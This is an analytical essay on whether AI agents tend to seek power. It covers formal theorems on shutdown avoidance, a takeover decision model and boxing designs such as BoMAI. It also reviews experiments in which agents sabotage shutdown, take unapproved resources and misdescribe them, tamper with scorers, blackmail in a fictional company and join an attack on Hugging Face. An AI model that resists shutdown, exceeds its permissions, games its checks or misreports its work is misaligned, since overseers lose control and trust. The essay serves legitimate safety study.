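V*(s) is the highest discounted sum of rewards that any policy can achieve from s under a given reward function, and R(s) is the reward of s. E is the average over a distribution of reward functions that the analyst chooses. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that, and the factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

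Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave then has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can move in one step to any of k states and stay there for good, it will pick the one with the highest reward, so its power is the average of the highest of k draws, which is k/(k + 1). This is 2/3 for two states and 3/4 for three.

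Because V* assumes the best possible policy, the definition can credit an agent with power it could never use. For any reader, some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but few people would say the reader has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a variant that counts only the policies the agent would actually find. Under this variant, an agent gains power by learning as well as by moving to a better position.

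### Counting goals

An agent in a small building can either press a button that switches it off permanently or walk into a corridor that leads to three rooms, A, B and C. It stays for good in whichever room it enters. Suppose for now that the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run, so the reward it gets in the corridor makes no difference.

Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to Off, A, B and C in 24 ways. Off gets the highest reward in six of them, so shutting down is best for a quarter of these goals and staying on is best for the other three quarters.

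A swapping argument gives the same answer without listing the cases. In any assignment where Off has the highest reward, we can swap that reward with A's, B's or C's. Each swap produces a different goal for which the agent stays on, and no two starting assignments lead to the same result. So for each goal that leads the agent to shut down, at least three lead it to stay on.

Turner and colleagues generalise this argument. They call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. They say that "most" reward functions favour one option over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour the first option as favour the second. The condition for this is a symmetry in the environment, in which the futures open to the agent after the favoured action include a relabelled copy of those open after the other. In the building, exchanging the labels Off and A turns "stay in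 Off forever" into "stay in A forever", which is one of the futures available through the corridor.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" shows that if a larger set of options contains a step-by-step copy of a smaller set, keeping the larger set open is optimal for most reward functions at every discount factor. Few environments are so regular. For an agent that maximises long-run average reward, however, only the states where it could end up need to match. Such an agent tends not to settle in any one particular state when others are available. Designers usually represent shutdown as a state with no exit, so these agents tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, walking into the nearest ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings possible, so most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghost.

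### How the horizon changes the count

The building satisfies only the weaker condition, because the agent reaches Off in one step and the rooms in two. With a discount factor below 1, the corridor's reward counts as well. The agent prefers shutdown when

R(Off) > (1 − γ) · R(corridor) + γ · (the highest of R(A), R(B) and R(C))

If all the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the right-hand side averages (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4. The share of reward functions that favour shutdown is therefore 1/2 − γ/4.

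| Discount factor γ | Share of goals that favour shutdown |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 37.5% |
| 0.9 | 27.5% |
| 0.99 | 25.25% |
| approaching 1 | 25% |

The corridor has a power of 3/4 and Off a power of 1/2 at every discount factor, but a myopic agent chooses shutdown half the time because the rooms lie beyond its horizon. Adding rooms increases the effect of the discount factor. With 99 rooms, only 1 per cent of goals favour shutdown when γ approaches 1, compared with 25.5 per cent when γ is 0.5.

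Even a far-sighted agent may have no reason to take the most powerful position. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where one path leads to three resting states and another leads to only two of them. With uniformly distributed rewards, the first path gives the agent a power of 3/4 and the second gives it 2/3. But the first path is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for any agent that wants one of the two states both paths reach.

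### From perfect agents to trained ones

No agent trained on a complicated task is optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the swapping argument still applies if changing the settings of an agent's decision procedure, such as its reward function, can redirect it. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it favours the first set, some fixed rearrangement of its settings makes it favour the second. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same settings as each other, at least n times as many settings make the procedure favour the second set as make it favour the first.

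In a simplified version of Pac-Man, the game can end with the ghost, a cherry or an apple. Of the six ways to assign three different utilities to these endings, two rank the ghost highest and four rank a fruit highest. The theorem covers agents that maximise utility, an agent that picks an ending at random, and one that dies only when a six-position dial is set to 1. It does not cover an agent that heads for the ghost whatever its settings. Because the theorem covers random choice, a tendency towards "power" in this sense does not require a plan to gain it. The tendency can arise entirely because the agent survives in more of the possible endings than it dies in.

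The result therefore depends on which outcomes an analyst counts. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player starts with five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. A procedure retargetable over immediate actions will usually do something other than climb down, even if climbing down is the only way to survive, whereas one retargetable over later outcomes will usually climb down, because survival leads to more of them.

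Whether a training method can be redirected also depends on how capable it is. Suppose the reward depends on the items an agent holds at the end, and the first room contains a key while a later room contains a sword. A method that can find the sword will train an agent to fetch it whenever swords bring more reward than keys, so swapping the two rewards redirects the agent. DQN, a well-known 2015 algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could make it do so. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that better training methods will generally be more retargetable. In their view, the agents of 2022 could not learn behaviour as complex as resisting shutdown, which is why they did not resist it, and this gives no assurance about more capable agents. They say that extending the argument to real-world agents is speculative.

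Training also narrows the range of goals an agent might have. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training, which they call the training-compatible goal set. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit the agent's behaviour. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

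Krakovna and Kramar suppose that a trained agent enters a situation from which it cannot return to any state it saw in training, and that it can either shut down or carry on. The rewards of the new states had no effect on its behaviour in training, so rearranging them produces a goal that is still compatible with that training. The swapping argument then applies as before. If the agent can reach n states that it can keep revisiting, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown, or three quarters when n is 3.

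In this model the agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can collect another state's reward each time it returns there. The argument applies only to states whose discounted number of visits is greater than one. For a state that the agent reaches on step k and never leaves, this means γ^(k−1) / (1 − γ) > 1. The discount factor γ must exceed 0.5 if the state is two steps away, about 0.82 if it is ten and about 0.97 if it is a hundred. As γ rises, more distant states meet this condition, so n grows and the share of goals that favour shutdown falls.

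Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, training picks that goal at random from the compatible set, the states and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, the discount factor is high, and the new situation is completely separate from the training states. The random choice of goal is the most doubtful of these assumptions. A neural network extends what it learned about coins, walls and people to new places, sometimes wrongly, as in CoinRun, rather than valuing each unfamiliar state independently of what it has learned. The theorem shows that good behaviour in training is compatible with many goals that would lead an agent to avoid shutdown, but it does not show how often real training produces them.

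*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a reason to expect power-seeking goals more often than if goals were drawn at random. An agent with ambitious goals that its designers did not intend would behave well for as long as it expected supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. This good behaviour would earn high reward, so training would reinforce the unintended goals that motivated it. The argument is informal, and it assumes that the agent already has such goals and understands its situation.

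### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that arguments for catastrophe need a much stronger claim than the theorems prove. An agent could avoid being switched off without harming anyone. It might not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals, or it might pursue some power without wanting enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

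He also argues that shutdown avoidance supports the wrong step in the case for catastrophe. A theorem about shutdown helps explain why people could not simply turn off an AI that tried to disempower them, but it does not explain why the AI would want to disempower them in the first place. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would gather resources to the detriment of everyone else, but they acknowledge that they have no formal account of when agents that seek power disempower others.

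Thorstad is right about what the theorems prove, but the gap is narrower if people are the ones who might switch the agent off. In that case, preventing shutdown may require control over them. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a simple model of this choice. An agent earns a reward of 1 per step, and people switch it off with probability p at each step. It can instead seize control at once, which costs it that step's reward and a further amount C but removes the risk of shutdown for good. Its gain from doing so is

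γ / (1 − γ) − C − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

For γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, cooperation is worth about 50 and control is worth 99, so the agent gains by seizing control if C is less than about 49. For γ = 0.9 and the same p, cooperation is worth 9.17 and control is worth 9, so the agent would not seize control even if C were zero. If people never switch it off, seizing control always leaves it worse off.

Saklakov assumes that takeover always succeeds. If failure left the agent with nothing, the far-sighted agent would need a better than 51 per cent chance of success, even if the cost C were zero. C also has to include everything else the agent cares about. For an agent that gives great weight to human welfare, C would be huge, which is Thorstad's point about the bank. The model therefore supports the claim that avoiding shutdown can lead agents to disempower people if they care little about them, but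 it doesn't show whether developers will build such agents.

Thorstad doubts that most goals would lead an agent to acquire resources and power. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea would have a goal its designers did not intend, but it would hardly be a danger to humanity. He argues that the known cases of badly mistaken goals mostly involve simple systems, and that language models understand instructions far better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise the objection, but it is weak evidence about goals, because an agent could recognise the objection and still act against it.

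### Do permutations say anything about real goals?

Thorstad's most inventive objection modifies the building example. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and there are three rooms outside it, the best of the twelve is in Dreamland for three quarters of the goals. By the same reasoning as before, most agents that care about long-run average reward would choose to spend eternity in Dreamland.

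A defender of the theorems could reply that an agent would see the nine states as nearly the same and value them alike. Thorstad accepts that this is reasonable, but points out that it undermines the original count, because if nine labels for sheep-counting amount to one outcome, the number of labels isn't good evidence about what an agent would do. The three rooms may also be more alike than they look.

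I think the objection succeeds against raw counting, though it does not make Dreamland a safety measure.

An agent whose goal concerns the outside world, such as curing a disease, gains nothing from a private network of states, however large. The relevant count is the number of outcomes the agent values differently, which depends on both its goal and the layout of the environment.

Thorstad's deeper objection is that counting rearrangements of an agent's goal doesn't show how the agent is likely to act, because it acts on the goal it has. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If these values were swapped, he would rob her, but it does not follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime.

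Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking only "in the absence of prior information", and that designers do try to specify good rewards. They replied that reward functions that avoid the problem may be hard to find. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem strengthens that reply by taking training into account, but it still assumes that rewards are drawn at random for every state outside training. The proportion of goals that favour power-seeking can be treated as a probability only if there is some reason to think the goals are about equally likely, and none of the theorems gives such a reason.

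### What random goals would favour

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, the assumption Thorstad attacks, that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He then asks which choices those desires would make rational. Like Thorstad, he distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he does not try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources on the way.

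Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources. He also uses "bias" in a weak sense, meaning only that the agent is more likely to pick an option than it would be if all the options were equally likely.

The preference for certainty comes from averaging. Suppose an agent can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and values each outcome at an independent random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two numbers, which is seldom very high. The toss is the best option for about 29 per cent of goals, while A and B are each best for about 35 per cent.

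Seizing power is usually a gamble. In an online discussion of his draft, Gallow said that more plans begin by gaining power, which favours such plans, but that they also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He did not know which effect would be larger in a given decision. Turner and colleagues' theorems support power-seeking more clearly, partly because shutdown in their models is a single state with a single reward. For an agent that cares about the wider world, shutdown could be followed by many different outcomes, which the agent can no longer influence.

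Philosophers also dispute the bias towards keeping one's desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent does not act irrationally by abandoning a goal, since it no longer has the goal that the change would frustrate. This may be correct about what rationality requires, but it gives little reassurance about an agent that uses its current goal to choose between plans. Such an agent would compare the results before changing its goal, and would reject the change.

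### Where the theorems predict most

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence contains some truth but often predicts little. In many situations, no option gives more power than another in any sense that would matter to most goals. One option might bring money and another allies, each opening possibilities that the other does not. The theorems do not rank such options, because neither set of futures contains a copy of the other.

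The prediction is more definite when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Under Turner and colleagues' definition, power is greatest in a state from which the agent can move to any other state in one step and stay there. The agent can get whatever it wants from that position, so we no longer need to compare resources such as money and allies. Reaching the position still has drawbacks and risks, including the loss of anything the agent values that it would destroy on the way.

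The theorems show that in environments with the right symmetries, a far-sighted agent would avoid shutdown under most rearrangements of its goal. This result does not require the agent to have human-like ambition or to optimise perfectly. The theorems do not give the probability that a trained agent will seek power over people, which depends on the goals that training produces and on what the agent would risk by seeking it.

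## Do today's AI agents behave as the theory predicts?

To learn which goals training produces, researchers have begun to study what trained agents do. Most of this work uses language-model agents, which are language models that can run commands, edit files and operate other software.

An agent that ignores an order to stop may have misunderstood it. Its behaviour is better evidence for the theory if it occurs only when it helps the agent achieve a goal, and if it continues even when the instructions clearly forbid it. The theory also suggests that such behaviour should become more common as models become more capable, or as developers train them with more reinforcement learning. Each published experiment tests only part of this.

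### Orders to shut down

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish the problems. OpenAI's o3 did so often, sometimes even when its instructions said it must allow the shutdown. The three researchers thought the models were trying to complete their task, not to survive.

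Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were at fault because they told the model both to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop it from solving them. They rebuilt the experiment for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. By their strict measure, the model complied only if it immediately asked for the next problem, letting the shutdown happen. It did this in 7 per cent of runs when the instructions did not mention shutdown, and in 84 per cent when they told it to comply. In many of the other runs, it tried something fairly mild, such as submitting its answers early.

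When the instructions added that shutdown took precedence over everything else, Gemini complied every time, even when told that the machine would be wiped and the model replaced. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. Schlatter and colleagues had also tried clearer instructions, but these did not remove the resistance completely. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) accept that ambiguity and sensitivity to wording explain much of the original result.

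The DeepMind result is evidence against an innate wish to survive, but the theory of instrumental convergence doesn't assume one. An agent that wants only to finish its maths problems has a reason to stay on only until they are done. Consistent with this, all three models complied every time when the shutdown order came after they had submitted their answers.

Researchers still disagree about how much instructions can achieve. If an agent takes its goals from its instructions, people can also instruct it to prioritise allowing shutdown, and a better model should follow that instruction more reliably. But shutdown is only one of many obstacles an agent may try to remove, and nobody can list them all in a prompt.

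An agent may also doubt that a shutdown order is genuine, since an attacker can plant a false one in a file the agent reads. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, gave agents a way to check the order's digital signature. They cut off records of programming work at one of ten points, inserted one of six requests to stop and recorded the model's response. The records came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each source, using every request at every point, for a total of 63,000 tests.

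The models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat. Failures were generally more common in a smaller set of runs without the signature check. In a further test, the team planted a false order in the data that the agent was reading, so that stopping was the mistake. The Terminal-Bench results were:

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a planted order |
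|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely failed to stop, but it also stopped for most of the false orders, so its good record is partly due to credulity. Fable 5 stopped for only one false order and ignored almost a quarter of the unsigned requests, but it obeyed every request it could check. In Fable 5, at least, most of the apparent resistance was probably caution about who was giving the order.

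Some failures came after the check had confirmed the order, so doubt about the sender cannot explain them. They made up 61 per cent of the failures on SWE-chat, 25 per cent on SWE-bench and 11 per cent on Terminal-Bench, and occurred in about one test in 200 overall. Some may have been mistakes, because in 18.5 per cent of the SWE-chat failures the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. Others were deliberate by the model's own account. For example, Kimi K3 confirmed one scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

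In the tests with the signature check, models failed least often when the message said that the requesting team had cancelled the task. This fits the idea that they were trying to finish their work, since finishing a cancelled task achieves nothing. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3 per cent near the start of the record to 1.2 per cent near the end, and models more often replied that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, failures instead peaked around the middle and then declined.

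These results do not show resistance growing with capability. Qwen, a fairly small open-weight model, had the highest rate of resistance on Terminal-Bench, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3 per cent on all three sets when they could check the order. A more capable model may be better at predicting that stopping will keep it from finishing its task, but it may also be better at following instructions and using the signature check, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

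### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues looked for a wider range of instrumental behaviour. The agent can complete each of their seven tasks by following an official procedure or taking a shortcut. In one, a team is about to exceed its cloud-computing budget. The agent can scale down services and request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the required approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to use an account with higher privileges, override a maintenance pause or disable the controls that are about to shut down the agent's machine. The prompt never mentions the shortcut, so the agent has to find it among the files and tools.

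Ten models attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions. They took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The counts for each condition follow from the totals and differences that the paper reports:

| Condition | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden (baseline) | 4 |
| Forbidden, and the agent is monitored | 6 |
| Rules are vague | 14 |
| Forbidden, and success is critical | 4 |
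| Forbidden, success is critical, with existential framing | 3 |
| Permitted and useful | 17 |
| Permitted but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, and the official route is blocked | 37 |

The two conditions that permit the shortcut support the theory most clearly. In these conditions, agents took the shortcut 17 times when it helped with the task and only once when it did not. These 18 cases broke no rule, so the overall rate of 5.1 per cent includes permitted shortcuts as well as disobedience.

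Blocking the official route had the largest effect. GLM-5.1, for example, had scaled down what it safely could and was still 500 credits short, so it took them from another team and reported that finance would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same obstacle, but it reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In most runs with the official route blocked, the agent did not complete the task.

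Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent. The eight models from other developers took it in 2.2 per cent of their runs combined, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, never took it. Such a large difference between capable models suggests that how a developer trains a model strongly affects how often it does so, though ten models are too few to establish this. Three of the seven tasks produced 85 per cent of the shortcuts.

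A review of the records of these runs found a clear task-directed shortcut in 83 of the 86 cases. In 74 of them the agent had first tried the official procedure, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or another document that set out the limits. Some agents then misdescribed what they had done. Gemini 3 Flash, for instance, called an unauthorised transfer a "finance-approved credit transfer". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues do not take such statements as proof of deliberate deception, and they found no coherent strategic planning against users' intentions.

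They also repeated the blocked-route condition with the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to report the obstacle.

### Interfering with the scorer

Language models normally stop receiving rewards when training ends, so researchers testing a finished model cannot observe it seizing a live reward signal. The closest behaviour they can observe is an agent interfering with the program that scores its work.

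METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined this kind of behaviour in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR (2026) concluded that agents given hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to. According to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, 16 per cent of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. One agent faked a screenshot of a web application as proof that it had finished. Another had accidentally seen the right answer and widened its stated margin of error so that its result would not look suspiciously precise.

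In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote that it knew of no case outside artificial scenarios where an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The report also discloses the limits of the exercise. Companies could withdraw without public notice and redact information about themselves, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment.

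A much more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

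Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. They soon found a way to produce answers that would pass, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They therefore put enormous effort into getting around this check, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built one. Many joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task.

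Much as in the argument about the box and the camera, the agents distinguished between doing the task and getting a passing score, tried to find out what the score depended on, and looked for ways to control it. An agent with an impossible task cannot earn reward honestly, so even a small chance of taking control is worth a try if failure brings no further penalty. The same reasoning fits the increase in shortcuts when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues blocked the official route.

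Some agents also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group, which the simplest version of the theory does not predict. An agent that cares only about its own reward would do this only if it expected to gain from it. These agents may have treated one another's success as a shared goal, or learned habits of teamwork from human text, but METR's findings do not show which explanation is correct.

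METR inferred the agents' motives largely from their written reasoning, which may not reveal everything that influenced them. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long records to examine, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

### Rival explanations

Misread instructions explain the maths experiment well, but they cannot easily explain why agents continued after confirming an order to stop, took shortcuts after opening the relevant policy, or joined an attack they knew was outside their task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that opening a policy does not prove the agent understood it, so confusion may still explain some of the shortcuts.

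Artificial settings are a more serious problem for some of the best-known results. In 89 per cent of the maths runs where Gemini disobeyed an instruction to allow shutdown, its reasoning included speculation that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. In 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic put models in a fictional company that planned to replace them. Most of the models resorted to blackmail even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement would have the same aims. Some wrote that self-preservation was critical. Lynch and colleagues could not tell how much a desire to survive, poor reasoning and suspicion of the scenario each contributed to this behaviour.

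Researchers have generally found less of this behaviour in more realistic tests. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report that Mia Hopman's team found low rates of scheming in realistic settings, and that the behaviour was very sensitive to phrases in the prompt that encouraged the agent to act independently. The Wiedermann-Möller team's own transcripts contain 11 clear cases where a model recognised that it might be in a test, and in ten of these it did not take the shortcut. This suggests that realistic tests may miss some misbehaviour, because a model that suspects a test may behave better. The attack on Hugging Face, which also happened during a test, had real consequences for the company.

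Language models are trained on many stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, and they may simply imitate those stories. If so, dramatic language in the prompt should make the behaviour more common. But models did not take shortcuts more often when the prompt made success critical or added existential framing. How often they took a shortcut did depend on whether it was useful.

A simpler kind of imitation fits the ShutdownMod results better. The model reads a long record of programming work with a request to stop at the end, and the most typical continuation of such a record is more programming, so some of these agents may have kept working without having any view about shutdown. In 77 per cent of the failures in runs without a signature check, the agent carried on without refusing or asking for a delay. Even with the check, the agent gave no reason in about half of the failures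 on SWE-bench.

Agents that pursue reward are also hard to distinguish from agents that want to complete their task, because completing a task normally brings a passing score. The impossible tasks separated the two to some extent, since the agents kept trying to pass tests that they could not pass honestly. But they had also been told, roughly, to pass the tests. A better experiment would make agents choose between the score and the task, the choice Turner uses to define a reward optimiser, and give them instructions that favoured neither.

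None of these experiments compares versions of the same model trained with more and less reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether that training causes the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether training contributed to the behaviour after an incident, including whether particular training runs reinforced it.

### Predictions that current agents cannot test

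The theory's most alarming predictions concern agents that plan far ahead, keep learning from reward and could defeat the people who oversee them. Such an agent would try to prevent anyone from ordering a shutdown. ShutdownMod begins only when the order arrives, so an agent that had manipulated its operator into never giving one would appear fully compliant, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiment also covers only goals given in the agent's instructions, and an agent with unintended goals from training might resist more.

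METR's early 2026 assessment concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it highly robust against attempts to stop it. Good behaviour from agents in this position is weak evidence against the theory, because a far-sighted agent that was unlikely to succeed would also behave well while it waited for a better opportunity.

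Progress towards agents that can handle long projects is easier to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, where length is the time a human expert needs. This differs from the planning horizon set by the discount factor γ, because an agent may finish a week's worth of human work in a few hours and give no weight to anything that happens afterwards. Still, an agent that cannot complete a long project is unlikely to carry out a long plan to protect its reward.

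METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results: models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, agents could complete tasks that take a person a working year about 20 months later.

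In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that such extrapolations apply to real work. He argues that agents inside OpenAI complete much shorter tasks than benchmark results suggest, and that the length of the tasks they complete with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

METR's newer tests also include work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Cohen's argument about reward assumes an agent that forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does. Success at programming tasks whose answers a computer can check does not show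 that current agents can form hypotheses that well.

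## Does a short planning horizon make an agent safe?

If the danger comes mainly from agents that plan far ahead, giving an agent a short planning horizon is an obvious precaution. When considering a long effort to gain control, a short-sighted agent would count the immediate drawbacks but give no weight to the later benefits.

### What a short horizon rules out

Suppose honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, while a campaign for control earns nothing for k steps and then 1 per step forever. An agent that discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per step prefers the campaign only if γᵏ > 0.6. For the agent to prefer it, the campaign must succeed within 4 steps if γ = 0.9, 50 if γ = 0.99 and 510 if γ = 0.999.

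In Saklakov's model of an agent that people might switch off, the agent similarly gains by seizing control only if its discount factor is above a threshold. With a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step, that threshold is about 0.91 if the agent gives up only one step's reward to seize control, and about 0.975 if it gives up another 10 steps' worth.

A stricter method than discounting is to divide the agent's life into episodes and have the agent count only the rewards of the current episode. In an episode of 100 steps, the campaign above is worthwhile for the agent only if it succeeds in fewer than 40 steps.

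A short planning horizon makes an agent less useful, because most valuable work takes a long time to produce benefits. The agent has no reason of its own to start an experiment whose results will arrive after its horizon. It also has little reason to learn, as with the myopic agent that kept pressing the steady button. Two designs are meant to recover some of this usefulness by having a person immediately judge how valuable the agent's work will be later.

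### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step the agent prints text of limited length on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator might, for example, ask for a research proposal and reward it according to how promising it looks.

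Each episode has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets 0 for every remaining step. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the reward of the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator after he leaves, and by then the episode is over, so power outside the room cannot increase the reward it is maximising.

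Cohen and colleagues describe a room that could stop information from leaking out. The operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage to block radio signals. He types by interrupting laser beams, so he never touches the computer. If the pressure in a vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and colleagues think a large company could afford this and that the operator would face less risk than a coal miner.

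At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the world-model it considers most probable and plans with it, whereas AIXI averages over all its world-models. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, because BoMAI ignores later episodes and so has no reason to experiment to improve its results in them. BoMAI is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from the mentor.

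### Rewards that depend on the world outside

The argument for the sealed room assumes BoMAI knows that its rewards are final once the door opens. But the computer stores those rewards in memory, which someone could alter later. BoMAI might consider a world-model in which its reward is whatever number the memory ends up holding. Under that model, it could increase its reward by tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that eventually changes that number.

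The sealed room leaves the same ambiguity as the box and the camera, as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. Cohen and colleagues try to remove this ambiguity with a prior that penalises memory use.

In their scheme, each world-model is a program with ℓ cells of working memory for predicting observations and rewards during an episode, and unlimited memory between episodes. A harmless model can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and compute the changes to it afterwards. A dangerous model needs extra working memory because it must compute the outside effects of the agent's actions before it can predict the episode's rewards. The prior multiplies a model's weight by a number β, between 0 and 1, for each cell of working memory.

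Cohen and colleagues do not specify how the prior depends on program length. Suppose it halves a model's weight for each extra bit, as Solomonoff's does, and that a dangerous model is 50 bits shorter than the harmless one but needs ten more cells. The dangerous model then has 2⁵⁰ × β¹⁰ times the weight of the harmless one. The harmless model has more weight only if β is below 2⁻⁵, or about 0.03.

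### What the theorems prove

The results about BoMAI's ability assume that its prior gives some weight to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy, and that its initial uncertainty is finite. Write pᵢ for the probability that the mentor takes over in episode i. The first theorem states that the expected value of

p₀² + p₁² + p₂² + …

is finite. The squares appear because pᵢ is proportional to the information that the agent expects to gain from the mentor, up to a maximum of 1. It gains that information only if he takes over, so its expected gain in an episode is roughly proportional to pᵢ², and there is only a finite amount to learn. The mentor may never become completely unnecessary. If pᵢ fell as 1/i, for example, he would lead about 7 of the first 1,000 episodes and about 14 of the first million.

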